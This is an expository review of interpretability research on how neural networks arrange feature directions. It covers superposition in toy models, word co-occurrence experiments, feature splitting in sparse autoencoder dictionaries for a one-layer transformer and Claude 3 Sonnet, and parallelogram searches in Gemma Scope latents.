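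This arrangement does not increase the total overlap. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the squared cosines between d directions in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For 20 directions in 10 dimensions, the minimum is 20. Two sets of ten mutually perpendicular directions reach this minimum however one set is rotated relative to the other. All of the overlap is then between features from different sets, which are active together with probability p² instead of p.

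Sorting the table of cosines by set would therefore give blocks of values near zero along the diagonal and larger values outside them. The cluster account predicts the reverse. If "related" means "active on the same inputs", the related features in this network have the least similar directions. Features that are active together need not cluster, and a network with enough dimensions can do better by keeping them apart.

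Correlations between features also affect which ones overlap. If features were grouped at random, each network would mix different ones, and researchers could find neurons that respond to several features by comparing networks. Elhage and colleagues warn that this test may fail, because the same correlations may lead networks trained on the same data to group the same features.

They also suggest a practical use for local bases. Within a narrow kind of input, researchers might be able to assume that the active features are not in superposition, which would justify methods such as PCA. But this would not be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

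### The order of events in training

The same features can be close together at one stage of training and far apart at another. Elhage and colleagues followed a network with three dimensions as it learned six features, in two correlated sets of three. The loss fell in distinct stages, and each stage corresponded to a simple movement of the feature directions.

The network first learned a linear solution of the PCA type. The variances suggest that such a solution captures the sum of each set first. If each set is active on a tenth of inputs, the direction for its sum has a variance of 0.076, about nine times that of any direction that only distinguishes the set's members. A solution based on the two sums would represent which set is active and how strongly, but would not distinguish the three features in it.

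The network then moved to a better, nonlinear solution, in which the feature directions pointed to the six vertices of an octahedron. Each pair of opposite vertices had one feature from each set, so features in the same set were at right angles to each other.

Some runs instead went directly to an antiprism (two parallel triangles, one turned relative to the other), of which the octahedron is the regular form, and others organized the features into opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suppose that the path depends on which shape the directions are closest to when the early stage ends. In any case, the octahedron seemed to attract the network strongly.

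Two earlier results make this sequence less surprising. Networks with two layers tend to learn a linear approximation to a problem early in training, although the theorem behind this result does not quite cover this data. In experiments on hierarchical sets of features, some networks also split the features' vectors in much the same way. Related features may therefore sometimes have similar directions because training has not yet separated them.

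### What the sets leave out

In these experiments, the features in a set are active on the same inputs, but their values when active are independent, which limits their total correlation. Over all inputs, the correlation coefficient of two features in the same set is (1 − p)/(4/3 − p), which is 0.73 at p = 0.1 and never exceeds 3/4. It falls to zero as p approaches 1, because the features are then almost always active and only their independent values vary.

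Merging would cause less error if the features' values were correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the values of two features when both are active, the error falls from p/12 to p(1 − ρ)/12. If two features are always either both 0 or both 1, a network can merge them without any error. Shi and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and on the training objective, not on correlation alone. The theory is also incomplete. *The Persian Rug* leaves correlated data as an open question and proposes starting with correlations simple enough to describe with a sparse graph, in which each feature is linked to only a few others.

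The objective matters because each feature in this network affects only its own reconstruction. In a language model, how much merging two features hurts performance depends on what later layers do with them. Two features that always have the same effect on the output could share a direction without hurting performance, even if their values differed. But singular and plural subjects need different verb forms, so merging the features for them would cause grammatical errors however often the two occurred together.

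## Word co-occurrence: when overlap helps reconstruction

In the 2022 experiments, a correlated feature was related only to the other members of its set. Words in ordinary text have many more connections. For example, "December" occurs with "Christmas", "January" and "snow", and each of these occurs with other words too. Prieto and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained the same kind of network on text to see how such correlations change the arrangement of features. Related words often had similar but distinct directions, and the overlap between them could improve the reconstruction.

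### Turning text into features

The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into records (lines or paragraphs). Prieto and colleagues listed its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words such as "the". Every run of 20 consecutive records became one sample, a list of 10,000 numbers with a 1 for each listed word that appears anywhere in the run and a 0 for each other word. This format, called a binary bag of words, discards word order and word counts.

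The training set had 1,621,198 samples and the validation set had 180,133. Neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records, so unless the split kept whole articles together, most validation samples contain almost nothing new to the network. The validation scores below may therefore be better than scores on unseen articles would be.

As before, the network compresses each list into m dimensions and rebuilds it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature now indicates whether one word is present, and the researchers know all 10,000 features because they chose them.

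Sharing a direction reduces error at a lower rate of co-occurrence when features are either 0 or 1. Take two words that each appear in a fraction p of samples, and let r be the share of one word's samples that also contain the other. Giving the words opposite directions produces a squared error of 2 when both are present, or 2rp on average. Merging them into the same direction produces no error when both are present and an error of 1/2 when only one is, or (1 − r)p on average. Merging is better when r exceeds 1/3, compared with 4/7 for features with independent values between 0 and 1.

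### Interference proportional to the signal

The derivation of constructive interference starts by removing the network's ReLU. PCA then gives the best solution, in which P = WᵀW is a projection. It keeps the part of any list of feature values that lies in the space spanned by the first m principal components and removes the rest. Pᵢⱼ is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ, so Pᵢᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ. With the best bias, the network operates on each feature's deviation from its mean, so fᵢ stands for that deviation here.

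1. Suppose the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less. The features may number in the thousands, but they then vary in at most m independent ways, and every list f lies in the space that P preserves.
2. The projection therefore changes nothing: Pf = f.
3. Row i of this equation is Pᵢᵢfᵢ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼfⱼ = fᵢ, with the sum over every j other than i.

The sum in the last line is the interference on feature i, so

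interference on feature i = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

The interference is an exact multiple of the feature's own value. If the direction has a squared length of 0.3, the feature supplies 30% of its readout and the other features supply the rest.

A case with three words shows how this works. Suppose the first two words never appear together, and the third appears exactly when one of them does. Its value is the sum of the other two, so the three features vary in only two independent ways. The projection is

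| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Word 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Word 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The best bias is zero in this case, so we can use the actual values 0 and 1 instead of deviations. If words 1 and 3 are present, the network reconstructs each as 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. It reconstructs word 2 as −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, because the two interference terms cancel. The network recovers every possible sample exactly, with three features in two dimensions and no ReLU. The direction of word 3 lies between the other two, at 60° to each. In the equilateral triangle of the polytope account, words 1 and 3 would each be reconstructed as 1/2.

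The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, which leaves a reconstruction error εᵢ. The interference becomes (1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ − εᵢ, which is partly signal and partly noise. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the noise, especially the small positive readouts of absent words. One network can therefore use the helpful interference and filter out noise, even for the same word. The benefit of overlap also depends on new text having the same correlations as the training text. If word 3 appears without either companion, its readout is 2/3, and each companion has a false readout of 1/3.

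### The size of the weights

The PCA solution needs much smaller weights than a solution that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the number of dimensions it preserves, m, so the squared lengths of the PCA solution's feature directions also add up to m. The ReLU solution needs directions of about length 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d, the number of features. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total would be about 200 for the PCA solution and about 10,000 for the ReLU solution.

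This difference matters if training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay and a layer with far fewer dimensions than there are features together push even a ReLU network towards the PCA-like solution.

But a network can also reduce its weights by dropping features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a nearly identical network on 1,000 independent features, some much more common than others, with between 10 and 100 dimensions. They varied the weight decay from −1 to 1, where negative values pushed each direction towards length 1. At the low end, almost all the features had directions longer than 1/2. With strong decay, only about as many features as there were dimensions did, and the network kept the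 most frequent ones.

Independent features have no shared variation that a projection could use, so strong weight decay reduces superposition. Prieto and colleagues argue that when features are correlated, strong weight decay leads to directions that overlap constructively.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify features by the kind of decoder that can recover them. They measure recovery with R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder reproduces. An R² of 1 is perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. A feature is in linear superposition if it belongs to a set in superposition and a linear decoder can recover it to within a chosen error. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can recover it that well.

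The three words above are in linear superposition. Two independent features in opposite directions are not in linear superposition, because a linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each. If the features are rare, they are in non-linear superposition, because a ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly.

These terms describe how a feature can be recovered, and they only loosely constrain the angles between feature directions. A feature whose direction is 89° from every other still counts as being in linear superposition, because its overlaps are not exactly zero and a linear decoder recovers it easily. The number of features in linear superposition therefore doesn't tell us how many features are in clusters.

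### Twelve features in a cycle

Before turning to text, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features, correlated like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a month, converted it to an angle on a circle and added a little noise. Each feature was then active with log-odds β cos(δ) + b, where δ is the angle between that feature's month and the chosen one. With the default settings in their appendix (β = 5 and b = −2), the chosen month is active about 95% of the time, a month two places away 62%, and the opposite month less than 0.1%.

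The linear network found the PCA solution at every size. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network found a similar solution, and its feature directions reproduced the circle. With six to ten dimensions, its feature directions formed opposite pairs instead. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the directions were at right angles, so the weights no longer contained any trace of the cycle.

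Six dimensions are also the fewest that can hold 12 directions without any positive overlap, and only if the directions are arranged in opposite pairs. The correlations keep the reconstruction error from such pairs low. At the default settings, two features on opposite sides of the circle are both active on about 0.5% of samples, compared with about 13% if they were independent. These pairs therefore resemble the anticorrelated pairs of Elhage and colleagues more than pairs of independent features.

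Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the circle with a sphere or a figure of eight. The linear and ReLU networks had similar tables of dot products when the layer had two or three dimensions, and different tables when the layer was larger.

The test is less informative about rare features, because each feature is active on about 36% of samples at the default settings. The experiments on correlated pairs had already shown that frequently active features favour solutions like PCA. Testing whether a ReLU network also learns such solutions when features are as rare as most words required the text data.

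### Clusters of related words

Prieto and colleagues displayed the directions of thousands of words using UMAP, a method that draws points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. They coloured the 4,000 most frequent words by category. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the categories, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

In a network with 200 dimensions, or one dimension for every 50 words, the map contained distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within the science cluster, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues trained the network with weight decay. In a wider comparison of networks with decay coefficients of 0 and 4, the clusters persisted over a larger range of layer sizes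 when the coefficient was 4. These results agree with the argument from weight size.

Such maps are weak evidence about angles. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods at the expense of larger distances, so a gap between two groups on the map may correspond to only a small difference in cosine similarity. Prieto and colleagues obtained similar clusters with t-SNE and PaCMAP, so the clusters are unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP alone, but those methods also emphasize local neighbourhoods. The maps are better evidence that a word's neighbours tend to be related to it than they are of how far apart the groups are.

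A word can also lie in the right cluster even though the network barely represents it. When Prieto and colleagues mapped only the words with an R² below 0.3, the words still clustered by meaning. They attribute this to the network placing a rare word on components it shares with more common words, which recovers the general topic but little of what is specific to the word. This is an intermediate case between separate and merged directions, in which two words have distinct directions even though the network recovers neither well.

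The clusters also formed when OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, replaced Wikipedia as the data, with ten records per sample. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to report at each position which words had appeared so far. Its word vectors formed clusters too, with 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 16,000 words and a weight decay coefficient of only 0.05. This task still involved recovering words that had occurred, while a language model predicts the next word.

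### Words that need their context

Prieto and colleagues tested whether interference can help reconstruction by comparing the network's readout of a word in real samples with its readout in an artificial sample containing only that word. If interference only did harm, the network would reconstruct the word best in the artificial sample.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. Each word's R² is close to zero when the word appears alone, but above 0.5 on validation samples. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", its readout is more accurate than when the word appears alone. The other words in the sample add to the readout of "Beatles", and the bias is negative enough for the ReLU to suppress it in most samples without the word.

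"Christmas" is more common, but when it appears alone, its reconstructed value is still only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" bring the value closer to 1, and context again helps in 81% of the samples that contain "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of pressure that occurs with words such as "barometric", context helps in every sample.

This makes reconstruction less accurate for unusual texts. A sample that mentions Christmas without the words that usually appear with it produces a weak readout, because the negative bias that prevents false positives in December texts also lowers the readout when the word is present. The network in effect uses the topic as evidence for the word. This reduces the average error, but a later layer that depends on whether the word itself appeared would get a less reliable signal in texts where the topic does not suggest it.

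### Months, Roman numerals and word frequency

The months of the year show how a cluster can have an internal order. In WikiText, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the correlations between months form a cycle. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the 12 months in the data, the first two components arranged them in a circle. The 12 feature directions in a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle, in the right order. (Circles can also form without correlations, in networks that compute with angles.)

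Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas". A sample that names every month adds almost nothing to it, because the contributions from months on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two months had perpendicular directions, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. The overlaps also follow the order of the calendar. This is stronger evidence that the overlap is constructive than the high R², which twelve nearly perpendicular directions would also produce.

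This order disappears as the layer grows. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals at many layer sizes, measuring overlap by the total size of the dot products within each group. Both groups were ordered in small layers. In larger layers, the directions of the months approached right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered way. This is probably because months are more frequent, so giving them separate dimensions reduces the loss more.

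Frequency also determined how the network stored other words. At a recovery threshold of 0.5, a network with 800 dimensions stored the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 of the 10,000 words were in neither group, presumably because the network did not recover them well enough. Some of the 522 may overlap constructively with related words, but others may have nearly separate dimensions, so we can't tell from these figures how common constructive interference is.

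### Why these words did not merge

The correlated pairs of 2022 merged when the network followed PCA, but the months follow PCA without merging, because the two datasets have different principal components. In the PCA solution, a feature's direction is given, up to a rotation, by its weights in the m components that the network keeps. Two features merge if they have the same weights in all m components.

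In the 2022 data, the two features of a correlated pair, a and b, have different weights only in the component (a − b)/√2, which a small network discards because its variance is small. Nothing else in the data is more closely related to a than to b. If even one common feature had occurred more often with a than with b, the two would generally have had different weights in the larger components too.

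For the months, suppose that the covariance of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The principal components are then waves around the year. Smooth correlations give the slowest waves the most variance, apart from a possible constant component that treats all months alike. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year and gives month k the direction

wₖ = (cos(30°k), sin(30°k)) / √6

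Neighbouring months are 30° apart, with a cosine of 0.87, while January and July are opposite. Two dimensions are enough to give all twelve months different directions because each component involves every month. Each month's vector has a squared length of 1/6, and the twelve add up to 2, the number of dimensions. These two components recover the season much better than they recover the individual month, which requires higher-frequency waves and therefore more dimensions.

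Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the same circle for word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn entirely from how often pairs of words occur near each other. To test how much the circle depends on months occurring near each other, they took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removed every entry for a pair of months, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the test left out "May" because it has other meanings.

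The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word a time of year at which it is most frequent, so that the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the interval between their times. The variance of the resulting components grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but removing the co-occurrences between months changes only 12 × 12 entries, so with enough seasonal words the removal has almost no effect on the main components. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

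*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this reasoning beyond calendars to other symmetries in co-occurrence. These include symmetries between major and minor chords, which give rise to the circle of fifths.

Whether two features merge depends on both how strongly they correlate and whether the rest of the data contains differences between them that are large enough for the network to keep. Words that share a topic can lie close together and remain distinct if they otherwise co-occur with different words. Near-synonyms that co-occur with the same words would be more likely to merge.

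### What carries over to other networks

Using longer samples favours clusters because it strengthens the shared structure that makes interference constructive. When Prieto and colleagues combined more records into each sample, so that it contained more words, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. However, a sample of 20 records covers a long stretch of an article, whereas a language model's activation vector belongs to a single position in the text, where far fewer features may be active together.

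The network also uses the same matrix to store features and to read them, so "December" can raise the readout of "Christmas" only if the two words have overlapping directions. In a linear network with a separate decoder, the decoder can reverse any invertible transformation of the feature directions, leaving the output unchanged. In the example with three words, the third direction would still have to be the sum of the other two, but those two could be at almost any angle to each other. Weight decay on both matrices removes most of this freedom, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when the two matrices match. Prieto and colleagues leave separate decoders for future work.

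Using words as features makes the experiment easy to check, but a language model may have one feature for "Christmas", several for its different uses, or only a more general feature for winter holidays. The experiment shows that clusters can form when the features are known and without a sparse autoencoder, so clustering need not be an artefact of the autoencoder. It does not show how much of the clustering in a language model comes from co-occurrence.

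There is not yet a complete theory of which mechanism a network will use. The argument from weight size compares two extreme solutions, but the trained networks combined them, so that frequent words were nearly separate and rarer ones depended on context. Prieto and colleagues can identify which changes favour constructive interference, but cannot calculate from a given covariance matrix and layer size which words will overlap constructively and which will need the ReLU.

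## A one-layer language model: similar latents in groups

The cluster account began in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a very small language model and found that the latents formed groups. Researchers could only estimate this model's features.

The model is a one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the Pile, a large public collection of text. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to 512 ReLU neurons, whose outputs form the activation vector. The researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes on 8 billion of these vectors. Most of what follows concerns the three with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, which have the same sparsity penalty.

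It is easy to find out what a latent does in a one-layer model because the computation after the neurons is linear apart from a rescaling. Multiplying a latent's direction by the remaining weights therefore estimates how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary as the next token. Training the autoencoder doesn't use these estimates, so they provide a separate check on what each latent represents.

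### One latent for base64, then three

Base64 encodes binary data as text, using letters, digits, + and /. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three that together cover about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

One of the three latents is active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The two raise the scores of largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives other digits much lower scores. This is because the tokenizer combines two neighbouring digits into one token, such as "89", so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The network has learned to use this pattern.

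The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it was particularly active on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the strings on which each latent was most active. The third latent's strings contained readable ASCII text and none of the other two latents' strings did, a distinction nobody had set out to look for.

The dictionary with 4,096 latents also has several for Arabic script. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main latent is typically active only on the second, while another is active on the first. The main latent also failed to activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), and a third Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. So the latents in a group can cover different parts of a subject instead of duplicating one another.

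### Latents that split and merge

The pattern was more complicated for mathematical writing. The smallest dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical text. To trace them into the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues compared the latents' activations rather than their directions. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations twice, once over the tokens on which the first latent was active and once over the tokens on which the second was active. They linked the pair if the larger result was above about 0.4.

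Taking the larger result allows a narrow latent to match a broad one. Suppose a broad latent is active on 100 tokens and a narrow one on 10 of them, both always with value 1. Their similarity is 0.32 over the broad latent's tokens and 1 over the narrow latent's tokens.

The linked latents and their effects on the output became more specific as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Other latents in that dictionary make "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely in abstract algebra, or "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in field theory.

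The links did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next. For example, a latent for "the" in machine learning could be related both to other latents for "the" and to other latents for machine learning. The groups would then overlap, and no ordering of the table of cosines would put all the high values into separate blocks along the diagonal. How tangled the graph looks also depends on the threshold of 0.4, which the researchers chose partly to keep the graph small enough to draw.

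### What the map can show

To see whether these groups also appear in the angles between directions, Bricken and colleagues pooled all 20,992 directions from the three dictionaries and plotted them with UMAP, the mapping method from the previous section. Latents for base64, Arabic and many other contexts each formed a tight group on the map. The researchers concluded that similar latents have small angles between them.

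UMAP placed the latents using only their cosine similarities, not their meanings. A group of base64 latents on the map is therefore good evidence that they are among one another's nearest neighbours, which would be very unlikely by chance.

Like the maps of words, this map is much weaker evidence about how small the angles are. With the settings used here, UMAP links each direction to its 15 nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so even a direction with no close neighbours ends up beside something. The researchers also let points sit closer together on this map than on their map of the two smaller dictionaries. In 512 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.044, so related latents would stand out from chance with a cosine of either 0.3 or 0.9. They could form a tight group on the map in both cases, even though features are mostly separate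 at 0.3 and close to merging at 0.9.

Pooling the dictionaries also creates some groups. All three describe the same network, so a latent that appears unchanged in each becomes three nearly identical points. This could explain some of the smaller groups, but it can't explain the whole base64 group, since one dictionary alone has three base64 latents and another has many. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that UMAP maps of latents often distort neighbourhoods because they squeeze so many dimensions into two.

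Bricken and colleagues also compared the weights of the three base64 latents directly. Their dictionary directions are similar. The encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active, are also similar, but the angles between them are larger. These larger angles let the autoencoder distinguish close directions.

### The conjecture of tightly packed features

Bricken and colleagues call the picture of evenly spread features the isotropic superposition model. Their results persuaded them that it left out something crucial. They proposed instead that:

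1. There is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find.
2. Many of these features belong to groups of similar ones, such as the same token in different contexts.
3. The network gives the members of a group similar directions, because they tend to be active together and have similar effects on the output.
4. A dictionary too small to have a latent for every feature covers each group with one latent or a few, which are less specific than the features themselves.
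5. A larger dictionary divides the group further.

The fourth step works only if the groups are tight. Suppose k features have directions of length 1, with a cosine of c between any two, and a single latent points along their average. When one of the features is active, the latent can reproduce a share (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of its squared length. This share is 50% for two perpendicular features and 90% for two with a cosine of 0.8. At that cosine, it stays above 80% however large the group is. One latent can therefore summarize a large, tight group with little loss, but a group of perpendicular features would need nearly as many latents as it has members.

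If the conjecture is right, choosing the correct number of latents matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary still gives a rough summary of the network's features. The conjecture would also explain why many latents in the smallest dictionary are active on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits the word. These latents are odd because the network doesn't need its neurons to predict what usually follows a given token. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "P", active in different contexts and with different effects on the output. They interpret the single latent as a rough summary of these. One of the larger dictionaries also has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the".

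### Why similar effects favour similar directions

In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature had an output of its own, so only correlation could make positive overlap useful.

A language model outputs a score for each possible next token, and many features should raise the scores of the same tokens. After a period, for example, the next token is likely to start with a space and a capital letter, whether the text is a novel or a legal notice. If the network has separate features for periods in different kinds of text, the overlap between their directions raises the scores of tokens that each feature should raise anyway. This kind of overlap does no harm even if the features are never active together.

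The base64 latents show how similar such effects can be. Suppose the letter feature should raise the logits of ten kinds of token by the same amount, and the digit feature should do the same for all of them except digits. As vectors of ten numbers, these effects have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Since the remaining steps are almost linear, the network can produce both effects with one large shared component and a small difference that controls only the digits.

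This example also helps separate the conjecture's two reasons for clustering, joint activity and shared effects. Letters and digits occur in the same base64 strings, but the two latents are mostly active on different tokens. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that were not active together ended up in opposite directions. Joint activity on a token therefore cannot explain why the base64 latents have similar directions, but shared effects can. Bricken and colleagues suspect that shared effects are the more important cause in general.

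But shared effects do not determine the angle between two features' directions. In this model, the 512 neuron activations pass through a 128-dimensional space on their way to the output, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions do not affect the prediction. If two directions have identical effects, but each has half its squared length in those unused dimensions and the unused parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the directions is only 0.5. Very small angles would need some further cause, such as pressure to keep the unused parts small. Bricken and colleagues did not test the shared-effects explanation on features they had chosen themselves, though they suggested toy models of features with similar effects as future work.

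### The same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet

A network with 512 neurons might have to crowd its features together in ways that a larger one would not. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activation vectors from the middle of the network, where each vector is the sum of all earlier layers' contributions.

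They then looked at the nearest neighbours of a few latents, measured by cosine similarity in the full space instead of on a map. Latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Latents with more similar meanings tended to have more similar directions, and the group had no sharp edge.

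The neighbourhood of a latent for immunology had distinct clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques, with latents for legal and social immunity well away from the rest. The neighbourhood of a latent for inner conflict had no clean clusters, though latents about balancing tradeoffs were some distance from those about guilt and reluctance.

Latents also split as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. But a larger dictionary can also reveal subjects that a smaller one missed. Both larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest has nothing related in that neighbourhood or among the nearest latents.

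How closely related the neighbours are depends on how researchers describe them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the report, warns against naming latents after the text that activates them most strongly, and claims that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that other San Francisco landmarks also activated it, but more weakly. If the notes are right, neighbouring latents with different names may be active on much of the same text.

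Later work has found splitting in other models too. Makelov and colleagues observed it in GPT-2 small, according to Shi and colleagues. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as pervasive in large dictionaries.

### Whether the finest latents are the network's own units

On a simple reading of the conjecture, the eleven San Francisco latents are closer to the network's real features than the single one is. Two kinds of evidence from the one-layer model support this. The more specific latents have more specific effects on the output, which the autoencoder did not see in training. Similar latents also appear when the network is trained again from a different random start. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent in a dictionary of 4,096 with the most similar one from a second network, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons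 matched in the same way.

These latents depend on the trained network as well as the data. When the researchers shuffled the entries of each of the network's weight matrices and trained a new dictionary, many of the new latents were for single tokens, and most of the rest were active on seemingly arbitrary text. But this comparison tested whether people could interpret the latents, so it does not show how much of the clustering in their directions comes from training the network.

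This evidence does not rule out that a specific latent combines several features. The latent for "the" in physics might represent one feature, or two that are active at the same time, one for "the" and one for physics. The penalty on active latents favours using one latent for both. A combined latent would also raise the probability of the names of physical things and appear in other networks. Latents that combined "the" with different subjects would point in similar directions because they all contained "the", even if the network's own features were at right angles.

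Bricken and colleagues think the network probably does have some features this specific. If it had only separate features for "the" and for physics, their effects on the scores would add up. The first would raise the scores of all words that can follow "the", and the second would raise the scores of physics words, including verbs that can't follow "the". Only a feature for the combination can give an extra boost to physics nouns alone. Such features would therefore help the network predict the next word, but this doesn't establish that any particular latent is one.

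There is also evidence that dictionary learning itself causes features to split. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies of concepts, so the base64 case does not show that the network lacks a general base64 feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the network uses a general punctuation feature. Jin and colleagues reduced splitting without making the reconstruction worse by penalizing latents with similar directions when they were active together. The same activations can therefore be described about equally well with more splitting or with less.

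The number of latents in a group also depends on how common its subject is. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text exceeded roughly one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, and the other two thirds were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the dictionary that had eleven for San Francisco. The dictionary therefore subdivided common subjects before it had covered rarer ones, so the size of a group is a poor guide to how many features the network has for that subject.

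Splitting may have no end point. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some properties might vary continuously, in which case a larger dictionary could always divide them further. They were still finding new and rarer latents in the largest dictionary they trained, which had 256 latents per neuron.

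## Measuring clusters in larger dictionaries: parallelograms, co-occurrence groups and overall shape

Maps and lists of neighbours had suggested that related latents lie close together, but they did not measure how strong the pattern was across a whole dictionary. Li, Michaud and colleagues set out to measure it in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), first released in October 2024. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Most of the results below come from Gemma-2-2b, a small model whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions.

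### Parallelograms of related words

In early models that learned one vector per word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". The four vectors roughly form a parallelogram, because the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". If the two steps are parallel but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid.

Perpendicular parts can combine into parallelograms whose corners form groups, like the latents that might combine "the" with different subjects. Suppose "male", "female", "royal" and "commoner" are perpendicular unit vectors, and "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are each the sum of two of them. The cosine between "king" and "queen" is then 0.5 because they share the royal part, and the cosine between "king" and "man" is 0.5 because they share the male part. The cosine between "king" and "woman" is 0. A dictionary with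 one latent per word would therefore have overlapping clusters.

Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms and trapezoids by computing pairwise differences between latent directions and clustering them. Pairs with the same relation, such as country and capital, should fall in the same cluster. They compared the unscaled differences to find parallelograms, and first rescaled them to length 1 to find trapezoids.

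The search found mostly noise. To see why, the researchers examined the activation vectors of word pairs with known relations in the model's earliest layers, where many latents correspond to a single token. Even these vectors were far from forming parallelograms. The researchers attribute this to "distractor features" unrelated to the meaning of the text. In layer 0, for example, the largest principal component of the differences mainly encoded how much the two words' last tokens differed in length.

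Differences in word length can make two country-to-capital steps look less parallel. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", and "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". Suppose the step from a country to its capital has length 1, and each letter of difference adds 0.3 along a perpendicular word-length direction. The two steps then have a cosine of only 0.67, although their country-to-capital components are identical. Removing the word-length direction raises the cosine to 1.

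The researchers removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA starts from differences that are already labelled by relation and looks for directions w that maximize

wᵀBw / wᵀCw

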